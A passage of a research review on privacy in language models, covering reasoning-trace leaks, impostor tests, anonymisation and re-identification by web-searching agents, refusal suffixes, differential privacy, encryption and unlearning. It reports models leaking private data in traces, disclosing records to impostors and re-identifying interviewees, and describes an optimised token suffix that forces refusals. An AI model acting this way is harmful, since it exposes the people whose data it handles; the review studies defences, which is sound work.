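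The models rarely followed instructions to replace private data with placeholders in their reasoning traces. Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data, and even DeepSeek-R1, which complied most often, used a placeholder in only 5%. Lengthening three models' reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made their answers about 10 percentage points more private but increased the share of traces with private data by about 12 points, because the models repeated private details while reconsidering whether to share them.

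A reasoning trace can reach other people if a service displays it or keeps it in logs, or if an attacker extracts it with a prompt injection. Models also sometimes include reasoning in the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age for a dinner booking, then kept reasoning in the visible reply and mentioned that the user was 41.

Newer models still leak protected records in their reasoning traces, but at very different rates. In Otroshi Shahreza's November 2026 tests, between 3% and 49% of complete replies exposed protected records only in the trace. Reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked records in the answer, the trace or both. For the larger Gemma 4 model, that total was 3%. One version of Olmo 3 copied protected records into its trace in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Adding an instruction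 not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

Traces can also contain inferences. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found cases in which an agent combined harmless fragments into a sensitive conclusion in its trace but left that conclusion out of its answer. Filtering the trace might catch some of these conclusions, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested several filters for personal data and found that no single one worked best for every model.

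When Green and colleagues forcibly anonymised the reasoning traces afterwards, the models became less useful, presumably because they needed some of the removed details to do the task. *SALT* (2025) instead steers a model's hidden states away from leaking as it reasons, and reports less leakage in three models without a loss of quality.

### Learning who may know what

Contextual integrity requires an assistant to give a fact to one person and withhold it from another. Fine-tuning experiments by Goel and colleagues showed that further training can damage an assistant's ability to do this or leave it almost intact, depending on the data.

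To test directly whether models could distinguish legitimate requesters from impostors, Otroshi Shahreza added an exception to the confidentiality rule that let a person's registered representative receive that person's data. With reasoning switched on, the Gemma 4 models and Olmo 3.1 32B met 81% to 100% of legitimate requests and gave data to impostors in at most 6% of cases. It is encouraging that these models protected privacy without refusing everyone, although the test can't show which part of their training was responsible.

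Reasoning helped weaker models with only part of the task. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B's rate of disclosure to people not named as representatives in the record fell from 73% to 28%. But when a user claimed to be the representative while logged in under another name, the model identified the mismatch, produced an explanation for it and disclosed the data in 91% of cases. The larger Qwen3 32B still gave diagnoses to 59% of representatives whose authority excluded health data.

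## What each kind of protection guarantees

Training an assistant to judge what it may share with whom makes leaks rarer, as does rewriting a text before posting it, but nobody can calculate in advance how many leaks will remain. Differential privacy and encryption provide mathematical guarantees, though these cover less than people tend to assume.

### Rewriting the text

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a comment that tools for masking names, places and dates fail to anonymize. The writer mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the "left shark" was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

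Their method uses one model to attack the text and another to repair it:

1. The first model tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. The second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
3. The first model tries again on the new version. The loop ends when it can't infer anything more or reaches a set number of rounds.

Staab and colleagues ran the loop on 426 Reddit profiles with GPT-4 in both roles, then had GPT-4 attack the results. Its accuracy was 86.7% on the original text, 66.3% after a commercial tool had masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop. Five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 without the explanations protected people less than two rounds with them.

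Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment and lost some of the meaning. On a scale where 1 means fully preserved, human raters scored the meaning at 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. The masked text scored lower, at 0.47, and was much harder to read.

Attributes with few possible values are the hardest to hide. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same loop with a newer model. The attacker's accuracy fell from 59% to 16% on location, but only from 89% to 75% on gender and from 74% to 68% on income. Staab and colleagues noticed that after the loop had removed every mention of a writer's sex, the attacker could still guess it from the topic, such as a choice of lipstick, so hiding it would require changing the topic.

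Shen and colleagues object that the loop also removes details the writer needs. A nurse asking how to negotiate a nurse's pay has to mention the job. Their method first infers the writer's purpose, sets a limit on how much the text may reveal about each attribute, and rewrites only the clues that don't serve that purpose. On one set of Reddit-style posts, this raised the score for preserved meaning from 0.83 to 0.96 with about the same privacy as the loop. On SynthPAI, however, the attacker inferred 41% of attributes, compared with 33% for the loop, so a writer who cares most about privacy would be better off with the loop.

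### When the attacker can search the web

An attacker who wants a name can search the web for anyone who fits the details that remain. Wen and Li tested this in *AgentDoxx* (2026) with 822 synthetic interviews, each built around public facts about a real person so that they knew whom the models should name. The five best setups each identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Wen and Li then tried several protections on 143 interviews in which at least one setup had identified the interviewee.

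| Protection | Average share identified by 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and other identifiers | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a model trained on past attacks marks as risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacker's model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3% of the interviewees, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and its dates. False details stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors. False details also make the interviews less useful for research.

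The privacy instruction has the best average of the protections in the table but is the least dependable. Two setups never named the right person under it, while Llama 4 Maverick named the right person slightly more often with the instruction than without it. In 37% of the cases where models withheld the name, their searches had already found it, and 58% of these replies still described the person in some detail. Someone who runs an open model can also leave the instruction out.

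Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 real interviews whose participants an agent had apparently identified. They ran three attackers against each protected version and measured how much it kept of the detail a researcher might want to analyse.

| Protection | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 26 to 40 | 96% |
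| One short request to a model to anonymise the text | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| One long request that also lists what to preserve | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| The loop by Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |

In AURA, the paper's own method, a model with web search first lists whatever could identify the particular person, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation. Other models then rewrite only the passages that reveal those details. The results are good, but AURA was tested against only three attackers, all from 2026. An interview transcript that is safe from them may not be safe from next year's models, and no one can take it back once it is published.

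Hospital letters are a more favourable case for simple replacement. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detectors and, except for dates, replaced anything that at least one flagged as an identifier with a realistic substitute. The detectors together missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person in 400 German discharge letters. In an October post with the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that, with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

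The study supports the narrower claim that software can find nearly all the names the researchers had inserted into already anonymous letters. Their attack for linking a patient's letters worked only 2.7% of the time on the unaltered text, so, as they acknowledge, its failure afterwards reflects the letters more than the protection. Company emails were a better test. The attack's success fell from 72% to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker trained on labelled examples, but the detectors also altered 38% of the ordinary words. Such mistakes are serious in medicine. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the false detections physicians reviewed in clinical notes had changed the note's meaning.

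None of these attacks involved web searches or attempts to infer attributes. The letters also kept their dates, so a colleague who remembers someone's absence might recognise the patient.

### Making the attacker's model refuse

Rewriting leaves the attacker's model free to guess. Yan and colleagues therefore add a suffix, a short string of tokens at the end of a post, that makes a model refuse when someone asks it to profile the writer. Their software starts with a draft suffix, swaps in random tokens, and keeps changes that raise

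J(s) = log p("I") + β log p("apologize" or "cannot" | "I")

where s is the suffix, p is the probability that the model's reply begins this way, and β sets the weight of the second word. In effect, it searches for whatever makes "I cannot" the likeliest start to the reply.

Adding a suffix to synthetic comments cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7% and hardly changed the text's meaning. Combining the suffix with rewriting cut accuracy to 0.2%. An attacker can still guess at random whenever the model refuses, which raises the success rate to about 13%. Qwen2.5 tended to answer even after first refusing, so for that model the researchers searched for suffixes that steer it to a wrong answer. These lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

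The defence is much weaker if the attacker uses a different model. Suffixes that the researchers developed on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones, cutting the attacker's accuracy from 33% to 7% and from 54% to zero, but these models are closely related to the first three. The search for suffixes needs a model's token probabilities, so the main results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro use rewriting alone, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the synthetic comments from 71% to about 27%.

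An attacker who notices the suffix can also delete it. The writer has to choose the suffix when posting, but the attacker can wait years and use any model that exists by then.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a computation outputs, whatever the attacker knows or does. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

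P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. Ignoring δ, an attacker who studies the model can't multiply their estimated odds that a patient's record was in the training data by more than e^ε.

| ε | Largest possible change in the odds | Highest probability the attacker can reach |
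|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

With ε = 8, a common choice for fine-tuning, the theorem still allows the attacker to become nearly certain. Real attacks usually fall far short of that limit. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a 2025 paper, fine-tuned a small Llama model using a low-rank adapter and ε = 10, and membership attacks did little better than guessing. At that setting, people rely more on test results than on the theorem.

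The usual way to train privately is called DP-SGD. At each step, it computes a separate gradient g_i for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. It then adds them up with random noise in proportion to C:

g = (1/B) × [Σ_i g_i × min(1, C / |g_i|) + noise]

where B is the number of examples in the batch. The limit stops a single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the movement that remains. Larger batches help because the noise is then spread over more examples. Google Research's *VaultGemma*, a post announcing a model trained this way, lists less stable training, much larger batches and more computation among the costs.

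VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes training batches of about 518,000 sequences. The developers prompted the model with the openings of roughly a million training passages and detected no exact or approximate memorisation, though they did in every other Gemma model. But VaultGemma scored only 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for GPT-2 XL from 2019. VaultGemma also uses an older training recipe than Gemma 3, so privacy isn't the only difference between them. More than a year later, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model.

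Private training can also make models less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the ordinary Gemma models. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles about AI products that didn't exist when it was trained. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning with ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the products.

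Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. This is the intended effect when the fact is a patient's diagnosis, but it can also keep the model from learning about a rare drug reaction that a hospital would want it to know. The model may invent a reaction instead, because private training spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones.

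Applying differential privacy directly to a text is even less practical. Li and colleagues tested a method that replaces words at random. At ε = 10 per token, no attacker identified any of the 53 interviewees, but the text lost all of the detail that the study measured. At ε = 140, the text kept 59% of that detail, and attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. AURA kept more detail, and attackers identified fewer people.

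The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), the guarantee for a group of k records is only kε. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times. Seven copies of a one-sequence document would have a combined ε of 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million. Someone with hundreds of forum posts in the data has practically no guarantee for the posts as a whole.

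### The smoker and the study

Differential privacy guarantees only that a person's own data won't be the cause of a bad disclosure. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes a 2006 warning from Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, that "a bad disclosure can still occur". *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer then raises his premiums. This harms Rick but doesn't violate differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits the example to Dwork and Pottenger.

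The insurer needed to know that Rick smokes and that smokers get lung cancer. It could see that Rick smokes, and the link between smoking and cancer hardly depends on his record. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that a definition strict enough to prevent this inference would have to stop everyone from learning that smoking causes cancer.

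Data can reveal information about a person who is not in it. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) repeats another of Dwork's examples, in which an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman and learns her height from a survey of Lithuanians.

Contextual inference works the same way. A model learns from many pages that people on dialysis have kidney failure, and no single patient's record makes much difference to what it learns. When someone pastes in the message about the late ferry, the model applies what it learned from training. Private training might weaken the inference by making the model worse at everything, but the guarantee doesn't cover the inference, and the message was never in the training data.

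Differential privacy therefore works well for someone deciding whether to contribute a record. It does not protect a shopper from having her pregnancy inferred from her purchases, although that inference can be a clear violation of contextual integrity.

Differential privacy also has a gap when many records share the same secret. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* gives the example of a genome, which also contains information about close relatives. An equivalent in text is a person's illness that a dozen friends have each mentioned online.

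### Noise, encryption and secure hardware

Adding noise to stored embeddings is one defence against inversion. If each embedding has to be private by itself, the noise must hide the difference between any two texts. Suppose a company scales its embeddings to length 1 and wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Two embeddings can be up to 2 apart, so the company would have to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5 to each number. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the noise would be about 200 times as long as the embedding, and search would stop working. Smaller amounts of noise preserve search but weaken the guarantee, and attacks on hidden states have already succeeded against several schemes that add noise.

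*ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores that a database returns, so the embeddings stay accurate. The noise still reduced the accuracy of answers. A Gemma 3 model that used the database answered 55% of questions correctly without noise and 39% with ε = 1. Its baseline, presumably its score without any documents, was 46%. With ε = 100, accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55%, but e^100 has 44 digits, so the guarantee was meaningless. The method also does not protect against someone who copies the embeddings.

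Homomorphic encryption avoids this trade-off by letting a server compute on encrypted data. The user encrypts the prompt x, the server runs an encrypted version F of the model f, and only the user can decrypt the result:

Dec(F(Enc(x))) = f(x)

With homomorphic encryption, the server sees neither the prompt nor the hidden states, so it has nothing to invert. But the computation is slow. The schemes handle additions and multiplications, so designers have to approximate many of a model's other operations, and every encrypted number takes up far more space than the original. Some designers settled for shuffling hidden states because it is faster, but attackers have broken that protection.

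Secure hardware is usually much faster than cryptographic methods because it computes on ordinary numbers. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, where the server's operator can't read it. Users have to trust the chip's maker, and the protection ends where the data leaves the chip, for example when a key-value cache is kept in ordinary storage. Response times and packet sizes may also remain visible.

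Neither method hides anything from the person who reads the reply. In the equation, the user gets back f(x), which is the reply an unprotected model would have written, apart from small approximation errors. If an assistant asks a colleague to book a room with a refrigerator for medical supplies, the colleague can infer that the user has diabetes, even if the service encrypted the calendar. Encryption could even help someone who profiles strangers, because the provider can't read their requests and so can't refuse them.

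### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular record. Retraining without the record achieves this exactly but requires another training run. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights and offer no comparable guarantee. The tests on invented families showed that a deleted fact may still be deducible from the facts that remain.

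It is also hard to check that a model has forgotten a document. Membership attacks are poor at detecting single documents in pretraining data, so a failed attack is weak evidence. Deleting a record from a company's own model doesn't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. The *VaultGemma* report notes that fine-tuning a model privately doesn't erase what it memorised earlier.

As in the smoker example, even a model retrained from scratch without the article about the man's transplant might still infer that he had one from other pages, or from his own posts if someone puts them in a prompt.

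### Keeping the secret out of the context

The most reliable way to stop an assistant from revealing a fact is not to give it the fact. If the context c doesn't contain the secret s, and nothing in c depends on it, then for every reply y

P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

If a program replaces a PIN with the word "PIN" before the model sees the prompt, the reply can't contain even a statistical trace of it. An attacker who asks the model for lists of random numbers and scores all 10,000 candidate PINs against them will get the same score for each. Unlike an instruction to keep the PIN secret, the replacement works however the model behaves.

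Withholding a fact from the model also prevents the model from using it. This hardly matters for a PIN or an account number, since ordinary software can insert it after the model has written the message. Li and colleagues mention similar tools that remove or generalize identifying details in prompts before a remote provider receives them. A diagnosis is harder to separate because a letter to a doctor may need it throughout, so someone has to decide in advance which tasks get access to it.

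The larger difficulty is meeting the condition that nothing else in the context depends on the secret. In the tests of assistants' messages, deleting the name of a medical condition from the user's memories barely reduced leakage, because the context still included the tax deduction for insulin. Maier and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced the names in public court judgments with a "person" placeholder and asked a model to pick the right name from a list of ten. The model was right 34% of the time, probably because it remembered the cases. On hospital letters, which were not public, it was right 12% of the time, close to chance.

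Ma and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing defence covered every part of a model, and none of the later methods does either. In the table, "none" means the protection doesn't address the leak at all.

| Protection | Profiling someone from their posts | Recovering a text from embeddings or hidden states | Leaks of training data | Clues in an assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking identifiers | Weak | Hides only the masked words | Hides only the masked words | Weak |
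| Rewriting against an attacker model | Partial, with no guarantee | Hides only what it removed | Hides only what it removed | Partial, if applied to the reply |
| Refusal suffix | Strong on the models it was built for, uncertain on others | None | None | None |
| Differentially private training | None | None | Strong for one record if ε is small | None |
| Noise on vectors or scores | None | Weak unless search suffers badly | None | None |
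| Encrypted computation | None | Strong against the server | None | None |
| Secure hardware | None | Strong inside the chip | None | None |
| Unlearning | None | None | Partial and hard to verify | None |
| Training on who may know what | None | None | None | Partial |
| Keeping the secret out of the context | None | Strong, unless other details imply it | None | Strong, unless other details imply it |
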